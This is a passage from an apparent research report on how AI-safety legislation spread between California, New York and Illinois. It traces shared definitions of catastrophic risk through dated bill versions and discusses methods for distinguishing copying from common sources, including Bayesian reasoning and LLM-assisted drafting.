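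Older documents are more informative here. In September 2023 the British government published an introduction to the summit that named biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control as topics, so the declaration's main categories were public about five weeks before Biden signed the order. On the American side, *Frontier AI Regulation* had already listed weapons designed by non-experts, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that evade human control through deception and obfuscation. The last item is very close to the order's wording, which makes the paper, or a related text, a better candidate for the order's source than the declaration.

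### Drafts, leaks and consultations

Unpublished drafts can make a copy look older than its source, as may have happened with the 2023 bills that resemble Workday's model bill.

Drafts can also contain wording that never reaches the final text. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of a June 2026 order included a request that developers give the government and some infrastructure operators 90 days of access to advanced models before release. In the signed version, the period was 30 days. A bill that took the 90-day figure from a draft would have no visible source in a collection of final texts.

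Consultations and expert groups create similar channels. CSIS notes that Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the California Report, was vice chair of the transparency working group for the EU code, which came out weeks after the report. An idea that appears in both documents could have passed in either direction during drafting, and the publication dates can't show which.

A researcher can reduce this uncertainty by recording, for each category, the dates of the earliest draft known to contain it and of the first public version. If the drafting periods of two documents overlap, the researcher should leave their order undecided in the table. Working out how an idea spread then requires evidence of contact. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of governments' public lists of their AI systems, gives examples, including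 borrowed templates, technical assistance and membership of the same professional networks.

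## One definition followed through California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois now define catastrophic risk in almost exactly the same words. Legislators went through at least seven versions of the definition between 2024 and 2026. In one step, New York adopted California's wording, and people who had seen the governor's edits described them to a reporter. Because this evidence of copying comes from outside the texts, researchers can use it to check whether comparing the texts would have detected the copying.

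In the table, the number of people in each version means people killed or seriously injured.

| Version | Term | Size of harm | Weapons | Cyberattack | Other crimes by a model | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (August 2024) | Critical harm | Mass casualties; for cyberattack and crime, alternatively $500 million | Creation or use | On critical infrastructure | With limited human oversight | Not listed |
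| Illinois HB 3506 (7 February 2025) | Critical risk | More than 100 people or $1 billion | Creation and release | Any | With limited human intervention | Listed |
| California SB 53 (27 February 2025) | Critical risk | More than 100 people or $1 billion | Creation and release | Any | With limited human intervention | Listed |
| Illinois HB 3506 as amended (March 2025) | Critical risk | More than 100 people or $1 billion | Creation and release | Conducted or assisted by a model | With limited human intervention | Moved to the rules on testing |
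| New York RAISE as first passed (June 2025) | Critical harm | 100 or more people, or $1 billion | Covered | No separate item | Autonomous conduct | Not listed |
| California SB 53 (8 July 2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 people or $1 billion | Expert-level assistance | Conducted or assisted by a model | Theft, extortion, and serious or violent felonies | Listed |
| California SB 53 as signed, New York RAISE as amended, Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Expert-level assistance | Without meaningful human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight | Listed |

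### What Illinois took from SB 1047

As passed by both houses of the California Legislature, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), does not list loss of control among its critical harms. The closest match is in its separate definition of a safety incident, which covers a model doing something on its own that no user requested, and the escape of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

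Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, but its findings reappeared in Illinois. HB 3506, which Representative Daniel Didech filed in February 2025, contains the same 56-word sentence on how AI could help people create and spread weapons of mass destruction. The finding before it, on the benefits of AI, is nearly the same, but the Illinois version changes the name of the state, leaves out wildfire forecasting and adds education.

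Two drafters would not write the same 56 words by chance, and SB 1047 is the older text, so whoever wrote the Illinois findings must have worked from it or from something based on it.

The findings of both SB 53 and New York's amending bill include a sentence about "remarkable public and private universities". SB 1047 contained the same claim about California in August 2024, more than a year before the New York bill, so the New York bill cannot have been the source.

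### February 2025

The definition in HB 3506 is a different matter, because SB 1047 had neither the 100-person figure nor the item on evading control. The nearest match is SB 53. LegiScan shows that the California Senate amended SB 53 on 27 February 2025 and again on 27 March. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) reproduces a copy from 5 March, which must be the February version. Its definition of "critical risk" is nearly the same as the one in Illinois:

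| Part of the definition | Illinois HB 3506 | California SB 53, February |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Foreseeable and non-trivial | Foreseeable and material |
| Weapons | Creation and release | Creation and release |
| Cyberattack | "A cyber-attack" | "A cyberattack" |
| Crimes | Under the Illinois Criminal Code | Under the California Penal Code |
| Loss of control | "Evading the control of its developer or user" | The same words, after "A foundation model" |
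| Harm that another person inflicts | Counts only if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | No provision |

The longest passage the two bills share word for word is 29 words, and SB 1047's definitions contain nothing like it. The two bills also define a "developer" in almost the same words, as someone who has trained a model using at least $100 million of computing power.

Both new bills even make the same mistake. They refer to advisers who deal with "critical harm from covered models and covered model derivatives", but only SB 1047 defined those terms. Each drafter could have carried the mistake over from SB 1047 separately.

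The bills had different purposes. HB 3506 would have required developers to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly audits. The February version of SB 53 covered only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. It used the definition to specify which dangers employees could report.

The Illinois General Assembly's record of HB 3506, *HB3506* (2025), shows that Didech filed the bill on 7 February, 20 days before California's amendment. The printed copy gives the introduction date as 18 February, nine days before the amendment, but that was the date of the bill's first reading.

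HB 3506 therefore listed loss of control before SB 53 did, unless SB 53's January version already included it. That version was probably a placeholder, since the bill stayed in the Senate Rules Committee until its author amended it. CSIS's statement that SB 53 was the first to add loss of control can be true of the bills CSIS tracked, but probably not of all state bills.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), which a committee adopted on 20 March, removed evading control from the list of critical risks. It would instead have required developers to explain how their tests accounted for that possibility. In April, Didech proposed a second amendment to HB 3506 that kept the shorter list, but the bill returned to the House Rules Committee before the House adopted it.

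### Who copied whom?

California's drafters had time to copy the Illinois definition, but other evidence points to a shared draft or shared advisers.

The March amendment to the Illinois bill made two changes that match the February text of California's SB 53. It replaced "non-trivial" with "material", and it made clear that the criminal conduct was that of "a foundation model". Other wording appeared in Illinois first. The amendment covered cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model, and the July version of SB 53 covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in" one. The amendment also described a foundation model as "designed for generality of output", a phrase that SB 53 contained by July.

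Each legislature could have been reading the other's bill, but the European Parliament had already used the phrase about generality in its June 2023 amendments to the AI Act.

The casualty and damage figures were also in use before Didech filed his bill. MIT Technology Review saw an unpublished draft of New York's RAISE Act in January 2025, and Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* reprinted its report. The draft used figures of 100 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, said his team had studied the criticism of SB 1047. Similar figures appeared in three states within about two months.

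*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, lists three outside sponsors of the bill: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, groups that sponsor a bill often help to write it. The Illinois record of HB 3506 lists only legislators. If one of the California sponsors also advised Didech, that would explain the match, but the legislative records do not show that any did.

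A common draft best explains the February match, though the evidence falls well short of proof. It would account for the long identical passages, the similar figures in New York and the traces of SB 1047 in both bills. Direct copying from Illinois to California is still possible.

### California's final wording

California's bill still used the term "critical risk" on 27 March, the date of the version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By 8 July the bill used "catastrophic risk" and had split the definition in two. One part set the size of the harm, and the other listed four "dangerous capabilities". A researcher who extracted only the definition of catastrophic risk from this version would find no mention of weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

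The July text also introduced the phrase "expert-level assistance", which specified how much help the model had to be able to give. The February version had covered the creation and release of a weapon without specifying a level of help.

By 5 September the drafters had merged the two parts again and reduced the four harms to three by putting cyberattacks and other crimes in a single item. This kept both categories but narrowed the cyberattack one, which no longer covered a model that merely assisted a human attacker.

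The committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says legislators had narrowed the bill to address opposition. It lists the merged definition among the changes, along with new exemptions and the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030. It describes the new threshold of 50 people but does not list the reduction from 100 among these changes. Lowering the threshold broadens the definition, so the wish to satisfy opponents does not explain the reduction.

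Some of the September wording resembles earlier wording in SB 1047, which referred to "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The February and July versions of SB 53 shortened this to "limited human intervention", and the final version has "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Two of the exemptions also resemble provisions in SB 1047. One concerns information already public, and the other concerns harm from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

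Senator Wiener wrote both bills, so his drafters probably went back to the earlier text. If a researcher compared each version of SB 53 only with the one before it, this wording would look new.

### How New York adopted California's definition

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with its own definition of "critical harm". According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), that definition set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The act also prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required a yearly independent audit.

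In December, before Governor Hochul had decided whether to sign the RAISE Act, the news site Transformer reported on her proposed edits. Lapowsky's article, *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, cited two unnamed people who had reviewed the edits. They said Hochul proposed to replace the whole act with minimally changed wording from SB 53. Her spokesperson declined to discuss the details.

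The later bill supports the anonymous accounts. Hochul signed the act on 19 December on the condition that legislators pass agreed changes in the new year, a common arrangement in New York known as a *chapter amendment*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the Assembly bill with the changes, A9449, appeared the day before the 2026 session opened. The Senate version followed on 8 January. That text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article in full and replaces it.

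New York's new definition matches the one in California's SB 53 for 78 words in a row, ignoring the labels on the items. The whole definition, including its exemptions, differs only in punctuation, how numbers are written and an added "or" before the last item in each list. New York's text cites the bills it replaces but not SB 53.

Three other comparisons reached the same result:

- Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart from the Future of Privacy Forum, calls the two definitions of catastrophic risk identical. It also notes small edits elsewhere. Companies in California must describe how they "approach" certain subjects, for example, while those in New York must describe how they "handle" them.
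- The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* also finds that the two laws use the same definition.
- Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, write that New York's act in many cases "directly copies the text" of California's. Singer was also a lead author of the California Report that SB 53 cites.

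New York still gives companies less time than California to report a safety incident, 72 hours rather than 15 days, although both states require notice within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Cooley traces the 72-hour deadline to the original RAISE Act. The final law allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, whereas Lapowsky reported that Hochul's proposal capped fines at $1 million. These differences suggest that legislators won some concessions.

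New York changed California's findings more than it changed the definition. California's findings say that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". New York's sentence omits these examples but is otherwise almost the same. A researcher who coded only the findings would conclude that New York had dropped the three risks, although its definition includes them all.

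The act that Hochul signed in December still contained the old definition and the audit requirement. California's wording became law in New York only when she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, so a database that paired the December signature with the current text would date the change more than three months too early. However, the governor's office had proposed the new wording before the December signing, about a month before the public could read it in a bill.

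### Illinois combined two laws

Illinois legislators turned SB 315 into an AI bill in May 2026. The Senate passed it on 21 May after adopting four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). That version uses a definition that matches SB 53's for 79 words in a row, rather than returning to HB 3506's. The differences from SB 53's are again limited to punctuation, the way one number is written and an added "or" in each list.

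By then California and New York had the same definition, so the definition alone cannot show which state Illinois copied. The rest of the bill shows that its drafters used both:

| Provision in the Senate-passed version of SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Companies describe how they "approach" each subject | Same verb | "Handle" |
| The state encourages reports about models below the frontier | Yes | No |
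| Officials must "strongly consider" security risks before sharing reports | Yes | They may consider them |
| Companies have 72 hours to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Large developers file a disclosure statement and help pay for oversight | No | Yes |
| Large developers undergo a yearly independent audit | No | No |

The first three provisions match only California's law, and the next two match only New York's. This agrees with Schweikert's report that legislation in both states was the model for SB 315.

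Smaller details also suggest copying. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "business trust", as SB 1047's did. The Illinois version adds a stray comma, making it "business, trust". Illinois also replaced California's definition of "artificial intelligence model" with a reference to its own law on "artificial intelligence". But the copied definition of a foundation model still uses "artificial intelligence model", which the new definitions no longer include.

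The Illinois audit requirement matches neither current law, but SB 1047, HB 3506 and the original RAISE Act all contained one, and legislators added one to SB 53 before removing it. The Illinois wording is close to SB 1047's. The California legislature's summary of SB 1047 says developers must hire an auditor "to perform an independent audit of compliance with" its rules, and the Illinois text contains the same eight words.

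A phrase in SB 315 may also come from HB 3506, whose March amendment required auditors to use people with "technical expertise in the safety of foundation models". SB 315 has the same phrase, with "frontier" in place of "foundation".

Under the Senate-passed version, audits begin in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois therefore adopted the definition from California's compromise but restored one of the duties California had dropped to reach that compromise.

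### Testing a federal text

Congress could adopt the same definition if it passes a national law on frontier AI. The best evidence of copying would be the less predictable details: "expert-level assistance", the 50-person threshold, and a single item that combines cyberattack with murder, assault, extortion and theft. A reference to CBRN weapons or a figure of $1 billion would be much weaker evidence.

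Even an exact match would not identify which state's law Congress had used. The reporting deadline might help, since 15 days would point to California and 72 hours to New York or Illinois. An audit requirement would point to Illinois or one of the older bills.

Federal drafts need the same attention to versions. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that a leaked draft of President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law. The published order did not mention it.

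### What the texts could not show

A researcher with every dated version, but no news reports or committee records, could have reconstructed most of this history. The texts show that Illinois reused SB 1047's findings, that New York replaced its definition with California's and that Illinois later drew on both states' laws. Other facts came from elsewhere:

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
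| Who proposed replacing New York's text? | The governor, according to two people who had seen her edits | Lapowsky's report |
| Why did the December law still have the old definition? | Hochul signed it on the condition that legislators would amend it | Cooley's account of her approval memo |
| Why did California narrow its definition? | To address opposition | The Assembly committee's analysis |
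| When did HB 3506 enter the legislature? | 7 February 2025, 11 days before the date on its printed text | The Illinois legislature's record |

The reason for Hochul's proposal is still uncertain. One of Lapowsky's sources thought a political group funded by AI investors had scared her. Her spokesperson said campaign donations do not affect government decisions. Phillips-Robins and Singer say she gave no public explanation and suggest that SB 53's approach seemed less likely to provoke the industry.

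The texts and public records do not show who wrote the definition that the two states shared in February 2025. Earlier drafts or correspondence between the states' drafters and outside advisers might show who did.

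## What shared text, citations and dates can show about influence

Two documents that share a long, unusual passage are almost certainly connected, but the passage alone rarely shows how. The definition that California and Illinois shared in February 2025 could have passed from one state to the other, or both could have received it from the same advisers. Even proof of copying doesn't show how much the earlier document changed the policy in the later one.

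### Five explanations for a similarity

Most similarities between AI policy documents have one of five explanations, or a mixture of them:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copying | A state takes a definition from another state's published law | A marked-up copy of the earlier text, or its mistakes in the later one |
| Copying in the other direction | The document published first takes wording from an unpublished draft of the other | Dated drafts and emails |
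| Common source | Two laws adapt the same international definition | An older text that contains the shared wording |
| Shared drafters | One adviser helps to write bills in two states | Interviews and records of who worked on each bill |
| Separate responses to the same evidence | Two governments read the same research on biological weapons and each add the category | The same category in different words, and notes showing that each government used the research |

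The same research paper could be involved in either of the last two situations that do not require contact. If two drafters copy a sentence from it, the paper is a common source of wording. If they accept its findings but write their own provisions, their documents will share a category but probably very little text.

### Galton's problem

Francis Galton raised a version of this difficulty in 1889, in response to a talk at an anthropology conference. As Gilardi explains in *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence* (2012), Galton argued that the customs of different societies could all derive from a single model. If so, a comparison of many societies might contain only one independent observation. The difficulty of telling borrowing from independent adoption is now called *Galton's problem*.

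Copying affects any count of AI laws. California, New York and Illinois all set their casualty threshold at more than 50 people, but New York took the figure from California along with the rest of the definition, and Illinois used text that the other two states had already enacted. The three laws are therefore not three separate judgements that 50 is the right number.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see borrowing where there was none. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion*, notes that a wave of similar policies can result from separate domestic causes, from chance, or from a common shock that affects every government at once. The release of a powerful model could be such a shock. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. CSIS reports that this prompted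 the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. If several other governments had proposed rules on cyberattacks in the same months, a timeline could have made them appear to be copying Washington.

Statisticians who study social networks call this *environmental confounding*. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) explains that people with social ties also tend to share surroundings that affect them. A related problem is *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to form ties.

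Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that observation alone generally cannot separate influence from homophily when the traits that bring people together are unrecorded. Their argument also applies to legislators. Suppose two senators know each other because both have worried about AI for years, and a researcher has no measure of that worry. A bill from the first senator is evidence of that senator's concern and, because the two know each other, evidence that the second senator is also concerned and may introduce a bill. The first bill therefore predicts the second, even if the second senator has never read it.

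Knowing who usually acts first is not enough to establish influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found that one person's past behaviour predicted a friend's behaviour better than the reverse, a pattern some researchers had argued was probably due to influence. Similarly, California could regularly act before Illinois because it has more AI companies, whether or not anyone in Illinois was following it.

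Shalizi and Thomas accept that outside knowledge can rule out a hidden trait as the explanation, and long shared passages provide such knowledge. Two senators who have worried about AI for years might each decide to regulate cyberattacks, but that worry would not explain why they wrote the same 78 words.

### How far a shared passage narrows the possibilities

This example uses invented probabilities to show how different kinds of evidence can help explain a similarity between two documents. The possible explanations fall into three groups: one document copied the other, in either direction; both drew on a common source, including a shared drafter; or their drafters worked independently.

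| Evidence | Probability under copying | Under a common source | Under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long identical passage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| The same category in different words | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Bayes' rule combines these figures with how plausible each explanation was beforehand:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / Σ P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ)

H is one explanation, E is the evidence, and the sum covers all three explanations. If the three were equally plausible beforehand, the results are:

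| Evidence found | Copying | Common source | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long identical passage | 49.97% | 49.97% | 0.06% |
| The same category in different words | 33% | 38% | 29% |

The identical passage nearly rules out independence, because it is 900 times as likely under either copying or a common source. It does not change how likely copying is relative to a common source, and neither would ten more passages of the same kind. The shared category barely changes the probability of any of the three explanations from its starting value of one in three.

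To tell whether a later document copied an earlier one or both drew on a common source, a researcher needs a detail that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose the earlier document changed the common source's wording, and the later document contains the same change. If the chance of the later document containing it is 0.8 under copying and 0.02 under a common source, the probability of copying rises from about 50% to 98%.

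The probability that two bills are connected before their text is compared also matters, especially when a program searches a large collection. If the chance of an accidental match is 0.001, about 180 of the 179,700 pairs in a collection of 600 bills would match by accident. If copying or a common source connects only one pair in 1,000, slightly more than half of all the matches would be between unconnected bills. Accidental matches are most likely for passages made up mainly of stock phrases. For a distinctive passage of 78 words, the chance is far below 0.001.

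### A common source: the OECD's definition of AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mainly wealthy countries, adopted a definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The table compares the revised definition with those in SB 53 and Article 3 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced online by the European Commission.

| Part of the definition | OECD (2023) | EU AI Act (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) |
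|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | "Machine-based" | "Machine-based" | "Engineered or machine-based" |
| Autonomy | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "Varies in its level of autonomy" |
| Place of the autonomy clause | Last | First | First |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Included | Included | Omitted |
| Objectives | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" |
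| Examples of outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | The same four | None |
| What the outputs influence | "Physical or virtual environments" | "Physical or virtual environments" | "Physical or virtual environments" |

The OECD and EU definitions match for 30 words in a row, ignoring punctuation. The longest match between the EU definition and SB 53's is nine words, "from the input it receives how to generate outputs". A program that searched only legislation could find that match and record the EU definition as the source of SB 53's. Adding the OECD's text to the collection would show that both may have taken the wording from the OECD.

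Officials have said where both laws' definitions came from. In December 2023 the Council of the EU announced that negotiators had aligned the Act's definition with the OECD's approach. The OECD includes the announcement in a list of official documents that cite its AI work. California's wording first became law through AB 2885, which created a standard definition of AI for the state's statutes. According to an Assembly committee analysis, the definition is "derived from" the OECD's, with minor changes.

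Without the committee's analysis, the wording alone would leave some doubt about California's source. California's "varies" resembles the OECD's "vary", but California puts the autonomy clause near the start, as the EU does. The committee also says the bill aimed to match "other major definitions", so the drafters may have consulted the EU text too.

Influence between the OECD and the EU could have run both ways. The OECD's explanation of its revised definition calls the update an opportunity to align with rules being developed in the EU and Japan. It also says that replacing "real" environments with "physical" ones brought the definition into line with "other international processes". The EU Act retains the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD removed in the same revision. The EU's negotiators may have settled that wording before the OECD changed its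 own.

The OECD had removed the phrase partly because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changed over time. California's version, in which one system "varies in its level of autonomy", can be misread the same way, but its odd wording helps trace later texts. Illinois HB 3506 defined an "artificial intelligence model" in the same 41 words as SB 53, including the singular "varies" and the words "engineered or". So its drafters probably worked from a Californian text, or something based on one, rather than directly from the OECD's.

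HB 3506 and SB 53 could both have taken their shared definition from existing California law, so the matching wording doesn't show that either bill borrowed from the other. The privacy advocacy group EPIC quotes the same wording from AB 2885 in its *California Legislative Session Roundup*. According to AGORA's *California (2024) AB 2885 (Artificial Intelligence)* (2024), AB 2885 became law on 28 September 2024, more than four months before HB 3506 entered the Illinois legislature.

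### CSIS's argument for coevolution

Unlike the OECD definition, frontier AI rules as a whole may not have an identifiable source. CSIS thinks it unlikely that they spread through a *Brussels effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's ability to export its rules. It argues that the American, European and voluntary frameworks evolved together between late 2023 and 2025 because many of the same people and organisations worked on them.

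The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047. Soon after Governor Newsom vetoed it, Bengio became chair of the EU code's working group on technical risk mitigation. CSIS adds that state lawmakers coordinated their bills, and that many of the same civil society groups took part in both the US and Europe, some of them funded by the same philanthropies. Because the industry is so concentrated, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI advised regulators almost everywhere.

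These connections show that ideas had many opportunities to travel in both directions, but not which ideas did. Bengio could have taken a proposal from California to Brussels, or been one of many people in both places who already agreed with it.

The contents of the state laws give some support to CSIS's doubts about EU influence. If legislators had copied the whole European approach, their bills would probably include the EU code's societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation, but they do not. The EU also applies its strictest duties to models trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the American threshold. But legislators could still have borrowed European procedures while choosing their own risks and thresholds.

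One abandoned provision of SB 53 looks like a borrowing of this kind. It would have required California's attorney general to propose new rules if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk. CSIS compares this with the European AI Office's power to designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. The provision could also have a domestic origin. Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 had criticised that bill for covering only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, so Senator Wiener's drafters had good reason to address the complaint even without a European example.

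The compute threshold in Executive Order 14110 is the best evidence of influence in one direction. CSIS calls the order the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI, and says its threshold became a benchmark for EU negotiators and for most state bills. The wording supports the claim about state bills. Both the order and SB 53 refer to "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The order came almost two years before SB 53 became law, so SB 53 cannot be the order's source. The words may have reached SB 53 through SB 1047, which used the same number.

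The European part of the claim is harder to check because the EU chose a lower number. Negotiators may have considered the American figure and deliberately gone below it, which would be influence that a text search could not find. Their working papers could show whether they did. Submissions from companies and advocacy groups would help test the wider theory. If one organisation had sent the same proposal to the EU and California, and both had adopted it, that would support coevolution through shared participants. If California's files contained a marked-up copy of the EU code, export from the EU would look much more likely.

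### Copying without effect, and effect without copying

Proof that a document copied text from an earlier one shows where the words came from. To show that the earlier document affected policy, a researcher also has to argue that policy would have been different without it.

A passage can remain in law but have little effect on what officials do. The trade agreement that Britain and the EU reached in December 2020 describes Netscape Communicator 4.x as "modern" email software, although its last major release was in 1997. The BBC's *Brexit deal mentions Netscape browser and Mozilla Mail* reports that the same text, which also recommends outdated encryption, appears in a 2008 EU law. The Home Office said Britain used the latest technology to share the data. If so, the copied recommendation did not determine British practice.

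Copied text can also make a law weaker. New York's amendment to the RAISE Act adopted California's longer list of risks but dropped the original act's audits and its ban on some deployments. A similarity score would show that New York's law had become more like California's, but not that it had lost these provisions.

New York's borrowing was selective, too. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. CSIS finds no such protection in the final RAISE Act, although an early version had one. New York's definition clearly takes its wording from SB 53, but how SB 53 affected the strength of New York's law depends on whether Governor Hochul would otherwise have signed the original act, vetoed it or negotiated a different compromise.

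Some influence leaves no shared text. Starke describes research by Kurt Weyland on how Latin American countries adopted Chilean-style private pensions. Bolivia's budget director, Helga Salinas, heard the architect of Chile's reform speak at a business conference and continued the conversation over lunch. She later described the meeting as the starting point of Bolivia's privatisation project. Weyland learned of it through interviews. Starke also notes that policymakers may rename a borrowed policy or hide its origin to keep the credit.

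Citations can be weak evidence of influence because some are ceremonial. The OECD's list of official documents that cite its AI work includes the EU's announcement about the definition of AI, which identifies a specific borrowing. It also includes a source note from a speech by the European Central Bank's chief economist and a footnote in a European Commission strategy. A simple citation count would give all three the same weight.

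In AGORA's text of SB 53, one finding states that California's working group on frontier models "has recommended sound principles", but doesn't name any. Later findings discuss transparency, whistleblowers and incident reporting, and may restate those principles.

### Language models as drafters

Documents can also match because the people drafting them used the same language model. Two officials who have never been in contact could ask the same model to define catastrophic AI risk and receive similar answers. The model would then be their common source, but researchers would have no published document to find.

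This possibility weakens the evidence from an identical passage. Suppose both drafters used the same model to write the passage in one of every ten pairs of documents, and each of those pairs had a 5% chance of a long match. The probability of a match without contact would rise from 0.001 to about 0.006. In the earlier example, an identical passage would then be about 150 times as likely under copying as under independence, down from 900 times.

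A model could also have learned SB 53's definition from its training data and reproduced it for an official who had never read the law. The wording would still have come from California, but the official could truthfully deny copying it.

How often governments use AI to draft policy is uncertain. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) reports a pilot study of 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. The study used Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote, to compare documents from 2021 with those from 2024 to April 2026. The 2021 estimates were close to zero. By 2026, four of the ten sources had statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. On average, the program flagged 7% of the text in each Chinese document and 5% in each American one.

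The results varied by source:

| Source | Average share flagged in 2026 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 13% | 7% to 19% |
| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | 11% | 2% to 21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 10% | 4% to 17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 8% | 0% to 20% |

The score for China's internet regulator is the most relevant to policy drafting, because the regulator writes many of the country's rules for generative AI. But the sample from its website also included news and commentary, so the score does not show that AI wrote the rules.

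The program found no sign of AI writing in the two American sources closest to AI policy: AI-related documents in the Federal Register and news releases from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The White House result means little because the sample had only five documents from 2026. Even if AI had written one in ten releases, a sample of five would contain no AI-written releases 59% of the time. The Federal Register result is much better evidence because that sample had 86 documents from 2026. However, the researchers cut 123 of the 386 Federal Register documents to 50,000 characters, so the program could not detect AI writing in the rest of those documents.

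Detection programs can also miss AI-written text that has been paraphrased, and they can be less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of document. Few independent tests have checked Pangram's accuracy in Chinese. Atkinson and O'Bryan want better methods for identifying which model produced a text and for distinguishing drafting from editing. Pangram helped to fund their study. None of the study's ten sources was a state legislature, so the results don't directly show how often AI helped to write bills like SB 53.

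A researcher can test a particular phrase more directly by asking several models to draft a definition of catastrophic AI risk without showing them any existing law. The test should include models whose training ended before California published SB 53. If those older models often produced "expert-level assistance", the phrase would be weaker evidence of copying than it seems. AI drafting is a poor explanation for New York's definition anyway, because two people had seen the governor's edits replacing the state's text with California's.

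### Corroborating evidence

A *redline*, a copy of a text with its changes marked, is among the best evidence of copying because it shows which document the drafter started from. The OECD published one for its 2023 revision and gave a reason for each change. Most legislatures do not publish a redline against another state's law, but committee analyses can serve instead, as the one for AB 2885 does. That analysis also lists the bill's author as its sponsor, whereas SB 53 had three outside sponsors, whose files might contain earlier drafts.

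Distinctive errors can reveal copying when no such record exists. Sharman (2010), in *Dysfunctional Policy Transfer in National Tax Blacklists*, studied official lists of tax havens and found recurring errors that governments were unlikely to have made independently. These errors included mistakes in country names, according to Arel-Bundock, Crasnic and colleagues. They helped Sharman conclude that policymakers under pressure to act on tax evasion had pasted in foreign lists without much thought.

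An error identifies a document's immediate source only if the error began there. The Netscape passage connects the Brexit agreement to the 2008 EU law, but in both it could have come from an older technical document. The undefined term "covered models" in the two February 2025 bills could likewise have come from SB 1047. A new mistake in one bill, repeated in the other, would be much better evidence of copying between them.

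Interviews can reveal meetings, private drafts and rejected options. They can also help to explain why a government copied, which identical wording cannot do. Gilardi groups the possible reasons under four headings:

- *Learning*: officials see that a policy worked elsewhere.
- *Competition*: they want to attract or keep investment.
- *Emulation*: they come to regard a policy as the normal response to a problem.
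- *Coercion*: a more powerful government or organisation pushes them towards it.

New York's definition would look the same whichever of these influenced the governor. Even detailed accounts of a decision may not show what caused it. Starke cites Lee and Strang's objection that Australia might have followed a British reform because of colonial history, economic ties or several other connections. People may also misremember events or overstate their own part, so researchers should check interviews against dated documents.

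Studying governments that did not copy also helps. Weyland found that officials in Brazil and Costa Rica had examined the Chilean pension model but chose less radical reforms. For frontier AI, Michigan would be a useful comparison because its pending bill covers developers based on how much they spend on computing. If Michigan's drafters had read California's SB 53 closely and rejected its approach, exposure to that law would not be enough to explain copying elsewhere.

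Comparison passages can show how much similarity to expect without copying. Shalizi and Thomas describe a version of this for social networks. To test whether one person influenced another, researchers find a third person who resembles both but could not have influenced the second, and use that person's apparent influence as a baseline. Any apparent influence above the baseline is presumably real.

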